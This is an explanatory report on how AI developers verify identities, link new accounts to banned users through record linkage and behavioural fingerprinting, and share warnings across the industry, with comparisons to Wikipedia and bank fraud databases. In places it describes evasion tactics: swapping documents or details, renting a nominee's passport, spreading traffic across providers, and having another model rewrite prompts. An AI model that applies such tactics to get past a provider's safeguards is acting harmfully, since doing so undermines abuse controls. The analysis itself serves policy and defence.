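The bans may have other explanations. Anthropic chooses whom to check, so the people it asks for a passport may already have looked suspicious. People who pass have little reason to post about it online. Anthropic's help page lists opening an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban after verification, so a Russian who opened an account in Moscow and later moved to Auckland could lose it for that reason. Still, several users in different countries said they were banned as soon as they uploaded their passports, which suggests that the passports at least contributed.

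Some users passed verification with Chinese passports and kept their accounts, while others passed and later lost access. This suggests that passports from unsupported countries do not all trigger an automatic ban. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing how often it closes accounts after verification, broken down by the document's issuing country and by whether the user appeared to be living there.

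Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) points out that Anthropic's ban on employees of Russian companies dated from the previous year, though Russian media reported it in November as a new ban starting on the 12th. That was the date of a revised usage policy, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the policy's changes as clarifications of existing rules.

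If Anthropic treats a Russian passport as a sign that the holder is in Russia, it will block emigrants who use their own documents, while a user in Moscow who hires a Tajik builder to take the identity check may still get access.

### Missing documents, stored faces and appeals

Some honest people have no document that the developers accept. Both developers refuse temporary paper IDs and mobile driving licences, and OpenAI also refuses expired documents and those from countries it does not support. A refugee with only a temporary paper, or a traveller whose passport is at an embassy, may be unable to verify their identity. OpenAI does accept residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which should help some migrants.

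People who do have a document must trust Persona with it. Anthropic says Persona holds the ID and selfie, encrypts them, and must delete them within time limits Anthropic sets, though the help page doesn't specify those limits. Anthropic can view the records, for instance to decide an appeal, but doesn't copy the images to its own systems or train its models on them. Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention.

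The privacy policy also allows for a facial geometry template, a set of measurements of the user's face. If the template leaks, the user cannot change their face as they would a password. Deleting the records quickly would reduce this risk, but a developer that keeps nothing from the check will not recognise a banned user's face or passport when they return. Anthropic could keep less than the full images, such as a coded form of the document number, but this would not identify a banned user who returns with a different document.

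The consequences of failing differ between the two companies. A user who fails OpenAI's check for advanced models keeps whatever access they already had. But staff cannot override or explain the result, and users can retry or appeal only in some cases. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer complained that they had passed Persona's check but were still refused the advanced models, with no chance to try again.

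Anthropic offers more help with a failed check, including a form for people who have used up their attempts. Users whose accounts it has closed can still log in to appeal. According to Meduza, one user wrote on X that he lost access after uploading a Russian passport and that an appeal had not restored his account, although he could still export his data. Anthropic's appeal figures for 2025 predate its document checks, and it has not published a separate figure for people who lost their accounts after submitting a passport.

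## Linking a new account to a banned one

An identity check keeps out a banned actor only if the developer recognises them when they return. If the actor uses a different document or sends a colleague to complete the check, the developer has to decide from other details the two accounts share whether they belong to the same actor, a task statisticians call record linkage.

### Adding up shared details

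Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistics office, published the standard method for judging whether two records belong to the same actor in 1969. For each detail, such as an address, it uses the probability *m* that two records of the same actor agree and the probability *u* that records of two different actors agree. The pair gains log₂(*m*/*u*) points if the records agree and log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)) points, normally a negative number, if they differ. Each point doubles the odds that the records belong together. A match on a rare detail adds more points than a match on a common one because different actors are less likely to share it.

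The table applies this to four details, with illustrative probabilities and points rounded to whole numbers.

| Detail | Chance that a returning actor's accounts share it (*m*) | Chance that two strangers' accounts share it (*u*) | Points if the same | Points if different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 40% | 1 in 10,000 | +12 | −1 |
| Address | 50% | 1 in 5,000 | +11 | −1 |
| Payment card | 20% | 1 in 1,000,000 | +18 | 0 |
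| Device | 30% | 1 in 100,000 | +15 | −1 |

A pair of accounts needs a high score to be linked because nearly all pairs are unrelated. With a million new accounts and 10,000 banned ones, there are ten billion pairs to compare. If 1,000 of those pairs are a banned actor returning, the odds against any one pair being a match are about ten million to one, and it takes about 23 points to make them even. A new account with a banned user's device and address, but a different name and card, scores 25, so the odds are nearly four to one that it belongs to the same actor. An account that shares only the device scores 13, and the odds are still more than a thousand to one against a match.

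Fellegi and Sunter set two cut-offs. Pairs that score above the upper one count as linked, those below the lower one count as unrelated, and a person reviews the rest. An account that shares only a name and address with a banned one scores 22 and would probably go to a reviewer.

Adding the points is valid only if each detail matches independently of the others. Flatmates who share a laptop also share an address, so a banned student's flatmate could score 25 without having done anything wrong.

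A second difficulty is that banned actors try to avoid a match, while people in a census or a hospital's files rarely do. A returning actor who replaces all four details scores about −3, as does almost every honest newcomer. The developer also has to estimate *m* from the returning actors it has caught, who probably changed fewer details than those it missed.

### How many flags are right

Like document checks, matching flags mostly honest people when offenders are rare. Suppose a million people open accounts and 1,000 of them are banned actors returning. The table shows the results for a matcher that catches 80% of the returning actors and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, and for two improvements to it.

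| Screen | Returning actors flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| First screen, then a second signal with the same error rates | 640 | 100 | 86% |

The second signal removes 99% of the false alarms but also misses another 160 returning actors. These figures hold only if its mistakes are independent of the first screen's. If the first screen matched an office address, checking the IP address adds little, because everyone in the building may share both. The content of the requests is better evidence, since another firm in the building is unlikely to be writing the same fraudulent emails. In its screen for trucking firms, GAO similarly checked whether the older firm had a motive to hide.

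Human reviewers can supply the second signal. They might notice that the shared address is a university residence, or ask the customer for an explanation. At 15 minutes each, the 10,790 flags from the first screen would take about 2,700 hours, more than a year's work for one person. An AI model could review them much faster, but it would tend to make the same mistakes as the matcher if it saw only the details the matcher used.

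The developer can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. If only 7% of flags are correct, closing every flagged account would be indefensible. Asking flagged customers for a document, or limiting their use for a week, would inconvenience 1% of honest newcomers and might be acceptable.

### Ban evasion on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's moderators keep public records of people they have caught running several accounts. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, used these records to find accounts that people had opened after being banned. They sorted each person's accounts by date and paired a banned account with the next one the same person created. They kept only the first pair for each person or organisation, which left 8,551 pairs.

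Half of the new accounts appeared within about five days of the ban. The new accounts lasted a median of three and a half days before moderators banned them too, compared with 18 days for the originals.

Niverthi and colleagues compared each real pair with pairs that matched the same banned account with an unrelated troublemaker's account. They measured overlap as the number of items two accounts had in common divided by the number that either had used. Overlap in pages edited averaged 0.12 for real pairs and 0.0001 for unrelated pairs. Overlap in vocabulary was 0.118 for real pairs and 0.046 for unrelated pairs. Usernames differed only slightly more in the unrelated pairs than in the real ones, and the researchers left them out of their detection models because usernames are easy to change.

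About 32% of the new accounts lasted longer than the ones they replaced. The people behind them chose usernames less similar to their old ones and swore less than before, while people whose new accounts were shorter-lived swore slightly more. But the longer-lived accounts returned to the same pages more often than the others did. Their owners had disguised how they behaved but still wanted to edit the same articles, much as the team from Marlow Data would still want to write fraudulent emails.

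The researchers then trained simple statistical models for several tasks. They scored most of these models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict at the time of a ban whether the user will return | AUC 0.78 |
| Tell a returning user from a harmless newcomer after three edits | AUC 0.85 |
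| Tell a returning user from another troublemaker at the time of the second ban | AUC 0.90 |
| Find the earlier account among about 50 candidates | In the top five 99% of the time |

A matcher that caught 80% of returning actors and wrongly flagged 1% of other people would normally have an AUC of about 0.9 or higher. The model that had seen three edits scored 0.85, so if only one Wikipedia newcomer in a thousand were a returning user, fewer than 7% of its flags might be right.

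The last result is impressive but came from an easy version of the problem, in which the correct account was always among the 50 candidates. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in half a year, and most new customers would have owned none of them.

All the returning users in the study had also been caught. Niverthi and colleagues cite Reddit's figure that its moderators identify only 10% of people who evade bans. If Wikipedia's moderators miss a similar share, the models were trained on the minority whose habits revealed them. The model for the third task worked about equally well on long-lived and short-lived accounts, which is mildly reassuring, but moderators had eventually caught both kinds.

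The study also excluded people who returned and behaved well. The researchers advise moderators not to punish anyone on suspicion alone, and to use such tools only to support human judgement in egregious cases. They warn that strict automated screening can discourage newcomers.

### Recognising someone by their requests

An AI developer can see much more of a customer's activity than Wikipedia can see of an editor's, including long private conversations, unless the customer has an agreement that they won't be stored. Anthropic has built what it calls behavioural fingerprinting, along with tools that look for coordinated activity across many accounts. In Anthropic's example, a single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data.

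This kind of evidence is useful against resellers, who can disguise almost everything else. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, points out that resellers can't hide the prompt, because the model has to process it to answer. Bans alone do little to deter resellers. One Chinese reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of bans among its ordinary business expenses.

But honest customers can make the same requests. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, lists common ways of extracting a model's abilities, such as asking it to explain its reasoning, grade another model's answers or produce training examples. Each also has legitimate uses, so a developer that relied on the pattern of requests alone would flag many researchers.

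Individuals may be harder to recognise than campaigns. A fraudster who returns with a few emails to translate sends much the same requests as thousands of other people. Writing style may help in a long conversation, but automated requests reveal little about their sender's style, and a careful user can have another AI model rewrite the prompts. Attachment to particular pages helped expose returning users on Wikipedia, but many AI users have no equivalent.

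eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* recommends comparing account, payment, network and request data. A developer can then link accounts through a shared card or similar requests, even if their other data differ. The developer may still not know who is responsible for a campaign after linking a new account to it.

CNAS proposes something similar for resellers that dissolve and re-form under new company names. The Commerce Department would tell American developers to look closely at any new intermediary whose equipment, staff, payment channels or traffic overlapped with those of a blacklisted one. That would catch a company like Tarn Software if it reused Marlow's staff and payment channels, but it would also cast suspicion on an unrelated firm that rented the same servers.

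### How banks share warnings

A banned actor can also avoid recognition by moving to a company that has never banned them. Banks have faced this problem for decades, and two schemes show different ways of sharing warnings about customers.

In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. A bank registers with FinCEN, checks that the other institution has also registered, and may then ask that institution about a customer. The law protects both from being sued for sharing, provided they keep the information secure and use it only for permitted purposes. Taking part is voluntary, and each bank decides for itself whether to keep the customer.

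Britain has a standing database, the National Fraud Database, run by the non-profit membership organisation Cifas. Companies House joined it in September 2026. Banks, insurers, phone companies and other members file details of people they believe have committed fraud, and search the database when somebody applies for a product. To file someone's details, a member needs evidence strong enough to support a report to the police. Under the rules, members must treat a match as a reason to investigate and must not refuse an applicant automatically.

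An entry for someone's own fraud normally lasts six years. Cifas records victims of impersonation separately, so that members check applications in the victims' names more carefully without treating the victims as suspects. People can challenge an entry with the firm that filed it, then with Cifas, and in many cases with the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

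The benefits are hard to measure. Cifas publishes estimates of the losses its members have avoided, but a lender that refuses an applicant never learns what that person would have stolen. The applicant may also have gone to a lender outside the scheme. A better study would compare how fraud losses changed at firms after they joined with how they changed at similar firms that had not joined. For section 314(b), counting exchanges between banks would show that they use the power, but not whether fewer criminals have accounts as a result.

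### What AI developers share

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to help detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

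The agreement allows members to share information about particular actors. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists "potential threat actors" among its examples of what members may share, and allows recipients to build profiles of them for safety and security purposes. But the examples of past exchanges in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* are mostly technical, such as security flaws and collections of jailbreaks. Anthropic likewise says it shares "technical indicators" with other labs, cloud providers and authorities. None of these sources describes a common list of banned customers, with or without passport numbers.

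Even sharing technical data can help developers identify an actor, as it did when Anthropic traced the Chinese distillation campaigns. Developers also share information by publishing threat reports, but this is slower, and the actors can read how they were detected.

In September 2026 three American security agencies recommended that developers share more intelligence. They warned that Chinese AI companies deliberately spread their work across providers "to avoid single-point detection" (Defense One, 2026). Some intermediaries, such as OpenRouter, split traffic this way as an ordinary service, passing customers' requests to many models. CNAS wants these companies to join the exchange because they know which customer sent each request.

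The Forum's scope is also much narrower than that of a bank's fraud database. Marlow's fraudulent emails would probably fall outside it, since they neither attack a model nor involve a capability that threatens large-scale harm. Smaller developers and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, were still not members in August 2026, so a banned actor could move to one of them without that developer receiving the members' warnings.

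### Antitrust and privacy law

Competitors that agree to refuse the same customer risk breaking antitrust law, which treats some group boycotts harshly. Sharing facts and deciding separately is safer, but lawyers still worry. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports testimony by Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, that members were cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

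In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, his written statement to a House subcommittee in June, Meserole (2026) said that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export-control law allow. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, issued guidance in 2014 saying that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. Congress wrote protection for such sharing into law the following year, but that law concerns conventional cybersecurity, whereas people running a distillation campaign usually pay for a service and misuse it without breaking into anything.

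Guidance would not stop private lawsuits. In September 2026 subscribers sued four AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development, as reported in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The case gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious about any cooperation, even though it does not involve banned accounts.

A bill that two senators and two representatives introduced in July would protect companies that share information about six kinds of AI security risk. These include distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security, and help with biological or cyber weapons. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and solely to address such a risk, and would need internal controls to stop staff from using the information for other purposes. The Just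 Security article, whose authors helped to shape the bill, supports it. Ordinary fraud is not on the list, so the bill would do little to help developers warn each other about Marlow.

The same bill would protect coordinated delays in releasing models, which are far more controversial. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about coordinated slowdowns, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A bill limited to sharing warnings about accounts might meet less resistance.

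Privacy law is a separate obstacle. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what service providers may disclose about their customers' communications. An exception allows disclosure to protect the provider's own rights or property, but CNAS considers it unsettled whether that covers sharing across an industry. CNAS asks for guidance confirming that companies may exchange signals other than content, such as account details, network origins and patterns of behaviour. EU data protection law also requires a lawful basis for sharing personal data and limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone.

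### Matching without handing over the list

CNAS suggests that developers share hashes, which are short codes computed from text. Technology companies already use a database of hashes to recognise terrorist images and videos. Two developers could compare hashes of their suspicious prompts without showing each other the prompts, and a match would mean that the same campaign had probably reached both.

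An ordinary hash changes completely if a single word changes, so it would miss most of the variations Anthropic described. Other kinds of code give similar results for similar texts, so they would catch more of the variations, but they also reveal more about what each prompt contained.

Hashing is weak protection for identity documents. If a passport number has nine digits, there are only a billion possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them within minutes, so anyone who obtained the shared list could recover the numbers. Private set intersection is safer. It lets two developers compare encrypted lists, such as one's new customers and the other's banned ones, and learn only which entries appear on both. The simplest versions find only exact matches, so they would miss a banned user who signed up with a second passport. Personhood credentials would prevent this kind of matching,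 because they give every service an unrelated code for the same person.

### When one company's mistake spreads

If developers shared the identities of users they had banned, it would be harder for a nominee to rent out the same passport for use with one developer after another. But sharing would also spread mistakes. Suppose five developers each wrongly ban one user in a thousand, independently of one another. Almost nobody would lose access to all five by mistake if each developer enforced only its own bans, but about five people in every thousand would if each also enforced the others' bans.

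Privacy-preserving matching does not solve this problem, because it shares mistaken bans along with justified ones. The rules of the British database suggest better protection. A developer should have solid evidence before adding someone, and other developers should treat a match as a reason to investigate further. Entries should expire, perhaps after a year for spam and later for more serious abuse. If an appeal succeeds, the developer that made the entry should withdraw it everywhere, and the others should reconsider any decision they based on it.

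The list would also have to record why a developer closed the account. If a reseller stole a customer's login, the customer is a victim, and other developers should protect that person's name from further misuse. Someone who lost access for living in an unsupported country may have done nothing that another developer forbids. If Anthropic closed a Russian emigrant's account because of their passport, and the list recorded only the ban, other developers might mistake the emigrant for a fraudster.
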